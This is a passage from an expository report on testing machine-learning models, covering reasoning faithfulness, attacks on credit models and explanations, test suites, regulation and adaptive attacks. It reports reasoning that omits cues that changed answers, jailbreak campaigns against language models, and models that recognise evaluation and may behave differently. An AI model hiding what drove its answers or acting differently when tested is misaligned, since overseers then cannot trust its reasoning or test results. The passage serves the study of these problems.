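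This is good evidence that the text can influence the answer, but it doesn't make the text a good explanation. The applicant who reads about high debt still doesn't learn that the manager's opinion led the model to emphasize debt.

Zaman and Srivastava also ran each question many times and counted it as a success if any of k reasoning texts mentioned the hint. When the hint was an expert's opinion and k was 16, one model's success rate reached almost 90%. They take this as a sign that single texts are incomplete. But if every question were alike, a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its texts would reach the same rate with k = 16, and a user normally reads just one text. They reply that chance mentions should raise the success rate similarly for all hints as k grows, whereas for some hints it barely rose. But it would also barely rise for a hint that the model almost never mentions.

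Their judge was weak. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its recall was 31%. The conclusions held when they repeated the main comparisons using only texts that contained none of the hint's words.

The hint test therefore gives strong evidence of an omission when a known cue changes the answer and the reasoning does not mention it. A mention of the cue is weaker evidence that the reasoning is accurate, because other reasons it gives may have had no effect. The lender's model, for example, could write that the manager expects a refusal and that debt is high, even though the debt played no part in its decision. The test also checks only the cue that the tester planted, and the model may be relying on another that nobody thought to look for. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) adds that such tests usually judge a whole response and do not examine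 what each step of the reasoning does.

Tests that look inside the model can add some evidence. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple detectors on a model's internal values from before it had written any reasoning. The detectors and a language model that read the complete reasoning were equally good at predicting whether the original model would use a hint. Other researchers make the model unlearn one step of its reasoning and see whether the answer changes. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its results on others.

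### Deleting words and passages

Feature attributions for a language model assign scores to words or passages. Testers can check the scores of these words or passages by deleting them, as with the credit model, and recording how far the probability of the original answer falls.

Text often repeats information, so deleting one passage at a time can mislead, as it did for the applicant who had a guarantor and owned a home. If a credit report and a bank letter mention the same debt, deleting either one may barely change the probability of refusal. Testing every combination of deletions would show whether the debt matters, but a file with 20 passages has more than a million combinations.

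Deleting a word can also reverse the meaning of the remaining text. If "not" is deleted from "has not repaid the loan", the model may rightly change its answer. The test then measures the effect of reversing a fact instead of removing it, as the tester intended to do. Deleting a whole sentence avoids this problem, but later sentences may refer to the deleted one.

When a test replaces text with a filler instead of deleting it, the choice of filler affects the measurement, much as the choice of a grey square or a blurred patch does in an image. Zaman and Srivastava used a single set of three dots because they had found in earlier work that repeated fillers gave less reliable results. A tester should try several replacements, and also remove random passages of the same length. If removing random passages lowers the probability as much as removing the top-ranked ones, the test does not support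 the attribution.

### Internal features under small changes

Researchers also explain language models by looking for concepts in their internal values, or activations. A common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that converts the activations h into a long list of features z:

z = φ(Wh + b)

W and b are numbers learned in training, and φ sets most of the features to zero. Researchers label a feature by examining the texts that activate it. If a feature is active mainly in texts about debt, they might call it "debt". The most active features then summarize what the model is representing.

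Li and colleagues tested whether this summary stays stable when one token changes. They attacked sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and measured the overlap, which is the share of the k most active features that stayed in the top k. If 2 of the top 5 remain, the overlap is 40%.

In the main test, on Gemma 2 9B, a single chosen token reduced the overlap with the original features to between 20% and 30%. In another version of the attack, one token nearly doubled the overlap with the features of an unrelated text. The attack could also control more than 60% of the individual features tested, and about 90% when the aim was to switch one off. It consistently failed to switch on the features that were least active at the start, probably because many of these respond to no text.

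The model might have processed the altered text differently, in which case the new features would be right. To check, Li and colleagues trained simple detectors on the activations to recognize one broad property of each text, such as whether it was a harmful request. After the attack, the detectors missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. This shows that the activations still encoded the broad property, but much else could have changed. Some of the texts had only five to ten tokens, so replacing one token could introduce a new subject that the features should reflect.

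Their test with synonyms is fairer in this respect. They asked a language model to replace one word in each text with a synonym, in 50 different ways, without trying to cause damage. Between 66% and 73% of the top features remained. Some of the loss may be trivial, because a feature that slips just below the cut-off lowers the overlap as much as one that disappears completely.

No synonym switched any of the selected individual features on or off. A lender that monitors one strongly active feature therefore has some protection against accidental rewording, but little against an attacker who can search for the right token.

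## Which test suites exist, and who requires such tests?

Free software suites contain most of the standard attacks and explanation tests, so engineers rarely have to write their own. The suites differ in what they run, how much access to the model they need and what they report. Any requirement to use them comes from laws or regulators, which have so far focused more on how well firms withstand attacks than on how well individual models do.

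### Suites for attacks

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library that IBM started and a Linux Foundation project now hosts. It contains evasion, poisoning, extraction and privacy attacks, as well as defences, and it works with decision trees and simple formulas as well as neural networks. Attacks such as PGD need the model's gradients, while others need only its scores or decisions. Some attacks accept a mask that keeps chosen features unchanged, which the lender would need if the employer confirms tenure. The tester still has to choose ε and check that the altered inputs could exist.

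Dioptra is NIST's platform for running and recording such experiments. The tester builds an experiment from plugins, which can call ART for the attack, and Dioptra stores the settings and results so that someone else can repeat the work. These records also help when an auditor asks months later how the lender arrived at a figure.

### Suites for explanations

Quantus calculates more than 30 measures of explanation quality for neural networks, including infidelity, maximum sensitivity and the weight-randomization check. OpenXAI focuses on tabular data, such as credit records. It provides data sets, trained models and explanation methods, and scores the explanations for faithfulness, stability and fairness. Some of its data are synthetic, so the tester knows which features matter.

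Both suites measure stability by recomputing explanations on randomly altered inputs. They do not search for the worst case, so they can miss instability that an attacker would find. For example, the lender scores the couple with incomes of (0.51, 0.50) by the higher income. If each income may change by up to 0.006, an attacker can lower the first and raise the second by that amount, which flips the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Random noise flips it only if the second income gains more than 0.01 on the first, which happens about once in 72 draws. A test with ten draws would therefore have an 87% chance of reporting a perfectly stable explanation.

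### Suites that cover both

Singapore's government developed AI Verify and released it as open-source software. It combines technical tests with a checklist of company procedures. The technical tests cover fairness, explainability and robustness, and the program puts the results into one report. For the checklist, companies provide evidence about matters such as monitoring and human oversight, so it touches on detection and recovery but does not test them.

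The US Defense Department's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a family of tools for models that classify images or find objects in them. One tool extends ART, another applies natural disturbances such as blur, and a third produces saliency maps. The tools all connect to a model in the same standard way, so a tester can pass attacked images from one tool to the next.

The Holistic AI library has separate modules for robustness and explainability. Its documentation page *Robustness* covers white-box and black-box attacks, including zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the gradient from queries. The page describes a model that withstands attacks as resilient, but does not discuss how an organisation would notice an attack or recover from one.

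| Suite | Access it needs | What it reports | Explanations recomputed under attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Gradients or queries, depending on the attack | Attacked inputs and robustness measures | No |
| Dioptra | Depends on the plugins | Logged settings and results | Only if the tester adds a plugin |
| Quantus | The network itself for many measures | A score for each measure | Under random changes |
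| OpenXAI | Predictions, and gradients for some methods | Faithfulness, stability and fairness scores | Under random changes |
| AI Verify | The model and test data | One report on tests and procedures | No, the two tests are separate |
| JATIC | A model in the standard wrapper | Separate results from each tool | Only if the tester connects the tools |
| Holistic AI | Gradients or queries, depending on the attack | Separate results from each module | Only if the tester connects the modules |

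None of the seven is designed to measure an organisation's recovery. ART comes closest to measuring detection, because it includes programs for flagging adversarial inputs or poisoned records. A tester can count how many attacks these programs catch, but not whether a clerk would act on the flags.

A lender that wants a joint test therefore has to assemble one. It can generate attacked applications with ART, recompute the SHAP values and compare them with the original values. The attack and the explanation must use the same model version, feature rescaling and baseline, or some of the differences will come from the software. An attack on the explanation itself usually takes extra programming.

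Open-source suites can also fall behind the machine-learning libraries they depend on. Before relying on one, an engineer should check the date of its latest release and try it on a model with known answers, because wrong results mean the suite is broken or badly configured. For the applicant at (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), FGSM should cause a refusal at ε = 0.06 but not at 0.04, and SHAP with the average applicant as its baseline should return 0.2, 0.9 and 0.

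### A full test run

Suppose the lender tests its credit formula before using it for another year. The threat model is an applicant who wants a loan, knows that debt counts against applicants and can understate it by up to 0.1. The employer confirms income and tenure. Before anyone runs an attack, the lender sets three limits:

- Under attack, it will wrongly approve at most 2% of the applicants it ought to refuse.
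- Without an attack, it will wrongly refuse at most 3% of the applicants it ought to approve.
- An attacker should be able to change the main reason for a refusal, with the refusal still standing, in at most 5% of correct refusals.

The third limit protects the notices that refused applicants receive and the lender's own records of why it refuses people.

The testers collect 1,000 applications that were not used to build the formula. Experienced staff have judged from verified documents that 500 should be approved and 500 refused. With the true figures, the formula wrongly refuses 10 of the applications that should be approved and wrongly approves 5 of those that should be refused.

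Then the testers attack the 495 correct refusals. Understating debt by 0.1 raises a score by 0.3, so the attack works on the 60 refused applicants who score above −0.3. The attack success rate is 60 out of 495, or 12%. The lender would then approve 65 of the 500 applicants it should refuse, or 13%, far above its limit. Because the formula is a weighted sum, these figures are the true worst case.

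A second attack looks for a debt figure that changes the main reason for the refusal without reversing it. For example, an applicant at (0.35, 0.65, 0.5) scores −1.55. Compared with the average applicant, debt contributes −0.45 and income −0.3, so debt is the main reason. If the applicant declares a debt of 0.55, the score rises to −1.25, which is still a refusal, but debt now contributes only −0.15 and income becomes the main reason. The attack succeeds for 99 of the 495, or 20%.

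The testers check the new explanation by resetting each feature to its average. Resetting income raises the score by 0.3 and resetting debt raises it by 0.15, which matches the attributions. The explanation is faithful to the false figures, so the lender has to deal with those figures, and a different explanation method would not help.

The testers then run the part of the test that the suites leave out. They put 40 invented applications with understated debts through the lender's live process, and only a small control group knows about them. Staff stop 22 before payment and a monthly check finds 10 more, but 8 go unnoticed until the testers reveal them. The control group cancels the payments. The testers record how long each discovery took and find that the false records from the unnoticed loans would have gone into next year's training data.

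The lender's first repair is to compare each declared debt with a credit agency's figure. If the declared debt is lower by more than 0.02, the application goes to a clerk, who asks for proof. The testers repeat the original attack, and it now works only for 4 applicants whose debts are missing from the agency's files. Adding the 5 original errors gives 9 wrongful approvals out of 500, or 1.8%, so the formula seems to pass.

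But that attack was not designed to get around the repair. An adaptive attacker would understate debt by exactly 0.02, which raises the score by 0.06 without alerting the clerk. This works for another 9 applicants, so the lender wrongly approves 18 of the 500, or 3.6%, and fails the test. For the second repair, the lender scores every applicant on the higher of the two debt figures. Small understatements then no longer help, and only the 4 applicants with missing records still succeed. However, some agency files list debts that people have already repaid, so the lender now refuses 14 good applicants instead of 10.

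| Measure, under an adaptive attack where one applies | Limit | Original | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly approved | 2% | 13% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Wrongly refused without an attack | 3% | 2% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Main reason changed, refusal unchanged | 5% | 20% | 6% | 1% |

The report should give the threat model, the limits and when the lender set them, the version of the formula, the source of the test data, and the software and settings for every attack and explanation. It should give counts as well as percentages. Nine failures among 500 applicants are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 3.4%, so this pass is narrow. The report should also include the failed first repair, because the next engineer may otherwise try the same thing. The 40 invented applications also need repeating, because improving the formula does not make the staff faster.

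A later change to the model can invalidate the test result. If the lender resets its constant from −0.8 to −0.64, every score rises by 0.16, and refused applicants who had scored between −0.46 and −0.3 come within reach of an attack that allows 0.3. Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics*, argue generally for building such checks into engineers' routine for retraining, releasing and monitoring models. The lender could run the attack automatically whenever a weight or a data source changes, and hold the exercise with staff only once a year.

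### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which normally include models that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or ready-made components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and attacks that exploit flaws in the model. The article sets no ε or minimum robust accuracy.

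Other articles set out part of the procedure. Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they defined beforehand, as the lender did with its three limits. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output. The instructions for users must state what level of robustness the developer has tested, what circumstances might reduce it and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that explains its output.

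An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has given developers of high-risk AI systems more time to comply. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month. The law postponed the duties for listed uses, including credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028.

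Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to carry out and document adversarial testing if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This duty has applied since August 2025. Its purpose is to find and reduce risks to society at large, so a developer could satisfy it without testing how the model performs when a lender uses it.

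None of these articles expressly requires anyone to test explanations under attack, though Article 15 arguably implies it in some cases. The article protects a system's outputs from outsiders who try to alter them, and if a credit system produces a list of reasons with each decision, those reasons are arguably an output too. The argument is weaker if the lender generates the reasons afterwards with a separate program. Until a court or regulator settles the question, a developer could plausibly test only the decisions under attack and describe the explanations in the instructions.

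### DORA and the ISO/IEC standards

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025. All but the smallest firms must test the computer systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year, by methods that can include code reviews, scenario tests and ordinary penetration tests. Authorities also select certain firms for threat-led penetration testing, a duty that TIBER-EU helps them meet.

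DORA does not mention adversarial examples or explanations. A credit model may fall within a threat-led test if it supports a critical function, but the testers would probably look for the easiest way to get a fraudulent loan, which may be to use a stolen password. The firm would then learn a lot about its defences without having tested the model itself.

International standards deal more directly with the model itself. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods, which prove that no change within a given range can alter an output. A very simple example is the proof that no budget below 0.05 can get the applicant at (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) refused. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes aims and methods for explainability. These documents are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them, and they treat robustness and explanations as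 separate subjects.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI standard a customer is most likely to see on a certificate. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, such as who is responsible for risks and how the organisation reviews them. Because the certificate covers the firm rather than its individual models, an auditor can certify that a lender has a sound procedure for testing models even if one of them has just failed.

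### British stress tests with AI in the scenario

In Britain, the debate has mostly been about stress tests of the financial system. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee published a report on whether regulators were doing enough about AI in finance (summarized in Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The committee called for AI-specific stress tests and criticized the Bank of England for waiting to see what happened.

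The Bank rejected that criticism in a letter that the committee published on 16 April. According to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, deputy governor Sarah Breeden wrote that the Bank was already running scenario analyses and simulations. The simulations test for herding, in which many AI trading agents react to a falling market in the same way and make the fall worse. The Insider's *Банк Англии смоделировал обвал рынков из-за скоординированного поведения ИИ-агентов* (in Russian) adds that the Bank is studying whether agents would herd less if their objectives took account of public policy. It also reports that the Bank was building AI scenarios into its tests of cyber and operational resilience, and that Breeden had raised the idea of AI-specific stress tests as early as October 2024.

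The emphasis then moved to cyberattacks using frontier AI, the most capable models. In May, *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* warned that such models could already outdo a skilled human attacker, at greater speed and lower cost. (The Bank is the Bank of England, and the FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, regulates how British financial firms treat customers and markets.) The statement tells firms to find and repair weaknesses faster and prepare to recover quickly from disruption, but a footnote says it introduces no new expectations. By November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability, and cited recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control AI agents.

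The Bank of England will include a frontier-AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore services such as payments. The Bank is also updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do, and it scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how the authorities would coordinate their response to simultaneous incidents.

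Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites unnamed people who say that turmoil caused by AI is one option for the Bank of England's next system-wide exploratory scenario. These exercises trace how a shock spreads through banks, investors and markets together. The current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies.

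| Exercise | What it examines | AI's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 resilience stress test | How firms and the sector respond and recover | Source of the disruption |
| CBEST | One firm's defences against a realistic intruder | A tool the intruder may use |
| System-wide scenario | How a shock spreads between institutions | A fall in AI valuations now; undecided for the next round |
| Simulated trading agents | How many agents behave together in a market | The thing under test |
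| A lender's own model test | One model's decisions and explanations | The thing under test |

Only the tests in the last two rows examine models, and the trading simulations study collective behaviour, so they would not find a weakness in one firm's credit formula. A bank could restore its payments quickly in the 2027 test even while applicants were still getting loans by understating their debts.

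### What British firms do about their own models

The FCA has come closest to asking firms to test the models themselves. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from the FCA's own testing schemes for firms. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that firms should stress-test their AI systems, keep fallback options and understand how far they depend on a single supplier or model. Firms' incident reports must also cover significant AI failures and near misses, which gives firms a reason to measure how well they detect them.

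These apply existing rules to AI, and the FCA proposes no new ones. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) lists practices that the FCA associates with safe use, including controls to ensure that decisions can be explained. It also reports that some firms assumed their AI's output was clear without checking whether customers understood it. One firm did check, by showing new complaint replies to a sample of consumers, who found them clearer. That is a sensible test of wording, but a refused applicant could understand a reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

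Firms themselves seem to want more emphasis on testing. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants in discussions in late 2025 said the traditional way of approving a model, by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, was no longer workable for complex AI. They suggested that firms rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that a working group of the AI Consortium, which the Bank and the FCA run with industry, included adversarial testing in a case study on explainability. The group also recommended testing both the whole system and its parts, because suppliers can update one part without the others. The minutes do not describe a test that attacks the explanations.

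Access to models is a serious obstacle to testing. The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of the industry, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Of 196 firms, 86% said they used AI, but most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that answered every part. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe those firms and not the whole sector. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems reported and 53% of the most important ones. For important systems from suppliers, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract.

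The survey also found that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, compared with 24% for systems from suppliers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Controls were stronger before a system went into use than afterwards, when fewer firms monitored it or reviewed it regularly. A model that its supplier may update at any time needs stronger controls after it goes into use than before.

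A lender that buys its credit model can still run some of the tests itself. The debt attack in the test run needs only the model's decisions, so the lender could repeat it after every update if the contract allows enough queries. The lender could not run PGD directly or randomize the model's weights without the supplier's help, so it would have to ask for the right to a white-box test when it signs the contract.

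## What does a passed test show, and what does it leave unknown?

A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, because anyone can repeat it and see the model fail, but a failed attack shows only that this attack, with these settings, did not work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that none does. The lender's first repair stopped the testers' old attack, but failed when they understated each debt by slightly less than the amount that would have alerted the clerk.

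Testers can use arithmetic to prove whether the credit formula withstands attack, but they rarely have such a proof for a large neural network, so the value of a pass depends on how well they attacked the network.

### Defences that passed and then fell

Researchers have repeatedly attacked defences that had done well in their developers' tests. Athalye and colleagues did this for image classifiers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues did it for a newer set of defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did it for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

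| Study | Defences | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | Six fell completely, one fell partly and two kept their claims |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | All had much lower accuracy than their developers had claimed |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 | All fell, most of them to attacks that succeeded over 90% of the time |

In total, attacks at least partly broke 32 of the 34 defences. This proportion is not a general failure rate, because Tramèr and Nasr chose their defences to cover a range of ideas. Athalye and colleagues used a more complete sample, the defences from one 2018 conference that were claimed, without proof, to withstand white-box attacks.

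Seven of those nine relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that the defence's design makes unavoidable. The lender who rounds figures before scoring them has the same problem. To get around it, an attacker can run the rounded model as usual but compute the gradient as if the rounding were not there, which gives (2, −3, 1) again. If a defence alters its inputs at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random alterations. These methods had large effects:

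| Defence | Accuracy in the developers' test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding brightness in coarse steps, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

The developers of the first defence already had evidence that their white-box attack was too weak. It had cut accuracy only to 80%, while images made to fool a different network had cut it to 67%, and a white-box attacker could have used those same images. The two defences whose claims held up both used adversarial training. One had 47% accuracy under attack, and the other had claimed only about 16%, at a smaller budget.

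Athalye and colleagues list five signs of obfuscated gradients: single-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, a larger perturbation budget does not make attacks more successful, and attacks sometimes fail even with an unlimited budget. Developers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all five checks and still owe its apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients.

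### Why adaptive tests also failed

By 2020, nearly all developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues found that these attacks were often badly designed. One defence used a separate detector for each class to reject suspicious images. Its developers' attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes, although an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class the network picks. Aiming at one wrong class at a time cut accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another. Tramèr and colleagues had thought the developers had done everything right and had expected the defence to hold.

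Another team had left the sign function out of its version of PGD. Its attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss function and over 32% with another. These loss functions normally give results within a few percentage points of each other, and the large gap led Tramèr and colleagues to discover the mistake.

Adding a defence to adversarial training can reduce robustness. The model in the first row of the table above ended at 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that hides random pixels and reconstructs the image. Combined with adversarial training, it had 32% accuracy under their attack, compared with over 40% for adversarial training alone. In both cases, the developers had probably trained against an attack too weak to find the worst changes.

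*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) gives some reason to doubt Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The paper's program assembles attacks from parts of earlier ones. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it did about as well or better. But a program built from known parts may miss a new kind of weakness in a defence.

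*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes how standard attacks make some defences look stronger than they are. These defences give a network extra "dummy" classes that absorb attacked images harmlessly. A standard attack stops as soon as the network scores any class above the correct one, even if that class is a dummy. Privacy tests can also overstate a defence's strength. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), attackers reconstructed substantially more of the training data after making simple changes to suit each defence.

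Nasr and colleagues broke language-model defences, most of whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Those developers had often reused a fixed list of old attacks or run a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time. These results show that the defences can fail, but not how much computing power an attacker needs, because the study deliberately gave its attackers plenty. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters that screen text for attacks, since these block less skilled attackers.

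### What a run without failures can prove

Statistics can turn a run without failures into an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent random trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

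After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials.

The limit applies only to inputs that arise in the same way as the test inputs. For example, if a tester adds random noise of up to 0.055 to the applicant at (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), there is an 84% chance that none of 300 draws results in a refusal. The tester would then correctly report a failure rate below 1%, since the true rate is about 1 in 1,775. But an attacker who can choose changes of up to the same size can get the applicant refused every time.

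Testers can also apply the rule to an attack. If an attack fails on 300 randomly chosen applications, it would probably work on fewer than 1% of similar ones, but a different attack might work on many more. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes campaigns of 50,000 attempts on two language models, using fixed methods of disguising harmful requests. At most 0.2% succeeded, a fairly precise figure given so many attempts, but adaptive attacks did clearly better on the same models.

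A test result can also go out of date quickly. In that study, the attack success rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% after a minor update. Part of the apparent improvement came from Fable 5 refusing to engage at all, which the study distinguishes from robustness.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten noisy copies of each of 30 applications are not equivalent to 300 different applications, because copies of the same application tend to pass or fail together. A run without failures is also weaker evidence if the lender tests several versions of its model and keeps one that passes. If five versions each have a true failure rate of 1%, each has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without failing, and there is a 22% chance that at least one will. The lender should test the chosen version again on new applications.

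### Guarantees from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against every attack within a stated budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The owner adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and uses the most common answer. A small change to the input moves all the noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same for any change with an ℓ2 length below

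R = σ × z(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each feature, and p is the share (more than half) of noisy copies that receive the winning answer. The function z(p) converts that share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

For the credit applicant at (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), noise with σ = 0.1 gives the score a standard deviation of 0.1 × √14, or 0.374. The applicant's score of 0.3 is 0.80 standard deviations above the cut-off, so about 79% of the noisy copies get the loan. R is therefore 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.080, which is exactly the shortest change that causes a refusal. With a neural network, the owner has to estimate p from a sample. If 789 of 1,000 noisy copies get the loan, the true share could plausibly be as low as 76.8%, so the owner can guarantee only about 0.073, and there is still a 5% chance that the sample was misleading.

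Smoothing leaves the credit formula's decisions unchanged, because the noise raises a score as often as it lowers it. With photographs, though, the noise makes recognition harder. With noise of 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was right for 67% of unattacked photographs, against about 76% for an ordinary network of the same design. For 49% of the photographs, it was both right and guaranteed against changes of length up to 0.5. More noise allows larger guarantees but lowers accuracy further, to 44% with noise of 1.0.

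A change of length 0.5 is small for a photograph. The classifier's input has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, so spreading that change evenly would alter each number by only a third of one brightness step. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that even changes too slight for people to see are usually larger than those covered by smoothing's guarantees. The method also needs a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to calculate its guarantee.

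An attacker can also go outside the budget. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) mentions the Shadow Attack by Ghiasi and colleagues, which makes changes that are large in total but hard to notice, such as a gradual shift in colour. The altered image receives its own guarantee for the wrong answer. The same can happen at the lender if the applicant at (0.6, 0.35, 0.5) declares a debt of 0.15. The score becomes 0.45 and the approval has a guarantee of 0.12, which is larger than the honest applicant's guarantee above. The calculation is correct but uses a false debt figure, so a large guarantee is not evidence that an input is genuine.

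### Do simulated attackers resemble real ones?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that a threat model should consider what an attack costs and earns. The attacks on the commercial phishing detector are one of their cases, and the attempts to fool ID.me's identity checks fit the same pattern.

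Athalye and colleagues recommend simulating a stronger attacker, who knows at least the model's design and training method, can query the model, and has no artificial limit on computing power. Testing against a realistic attacker shows what is likely to happen this year, but a stronger one is needed to find out what could happen once someone has a reason to try harder. For the lender, the realistic attack is also the strongest, because understating debt by the full 0.1 takes no mathematics and is the worst case in its threat model.

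A simulated attacker can be stronger than a real one in some respects and weaker in others. A tester may have the model's parameters and face no risk of prosecution, but has to keep changes to the input within ε, whereas a criminal can invent an entire applicant, bribe a clerk or steal a password.

Attacks on language models can be written in ordinary language. Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable on text, and they report that skilled people still routinely break models and defences that automated attacks cannot. This fits Apruzzese and colleagues' description of attackers who do not use gradients, but it also shows that an attack can be simple to carry out and still hard to stop. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that some recent language models can recognize when they are being tested, so these models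 may behave differently in use.

Records of real incidents can correct a tester's assumptions, but they include only the attacks that someone noticed. An incident log would have missed the 8 false applications that nobody at the lender found, which were the most successful attacks. A log also cannot show what attackers would do next if the lender blocked their favourite method. The incident reports that the FCA requires may in time provide better figures, at least for finance.

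### The impossibility theorems for feature attribution

Explanations have limits that better testing cannot remove. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study whether an attribution can tell a user what happens if one feature changes. For example, a refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and integrated gradients have:

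- A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the baseline.
- A linear method, applied to a model that adds up separate functions of single features, attributes to each feature only what its own function contributes.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its present value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. It further assumes that the model comes from a class flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and differently outside it. Neural networks normally satisfy this second assumption, but weighted sums do not.

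Suppose the lender replaces the income part of its formula with a small neural network and keeps the debt and tenure parts. The table shows how many points each version gives for income.

| Income | Points from the formula | Points from the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (average applicant) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.57 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| 0.60 (this applicant) | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.14 |

Any complete and linear method attributes 1.20 − 1.00 = 0.20 to income in both versions. Yet a small rise in income helps the applicant under the formula and hurts under the network. Someone who sees only the 0.20 has to give the same answer for both. If that person says "a rise would help" with probability q, the answer is right with probability q for the formula and 1 − q for the network. The two always add up to 1, as they would with a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a pair of models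 exists for any two kinds of local behaviour, and write the result as

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity and sensitivity here are the probabilities of a right answer for the least favourable model of each kind.

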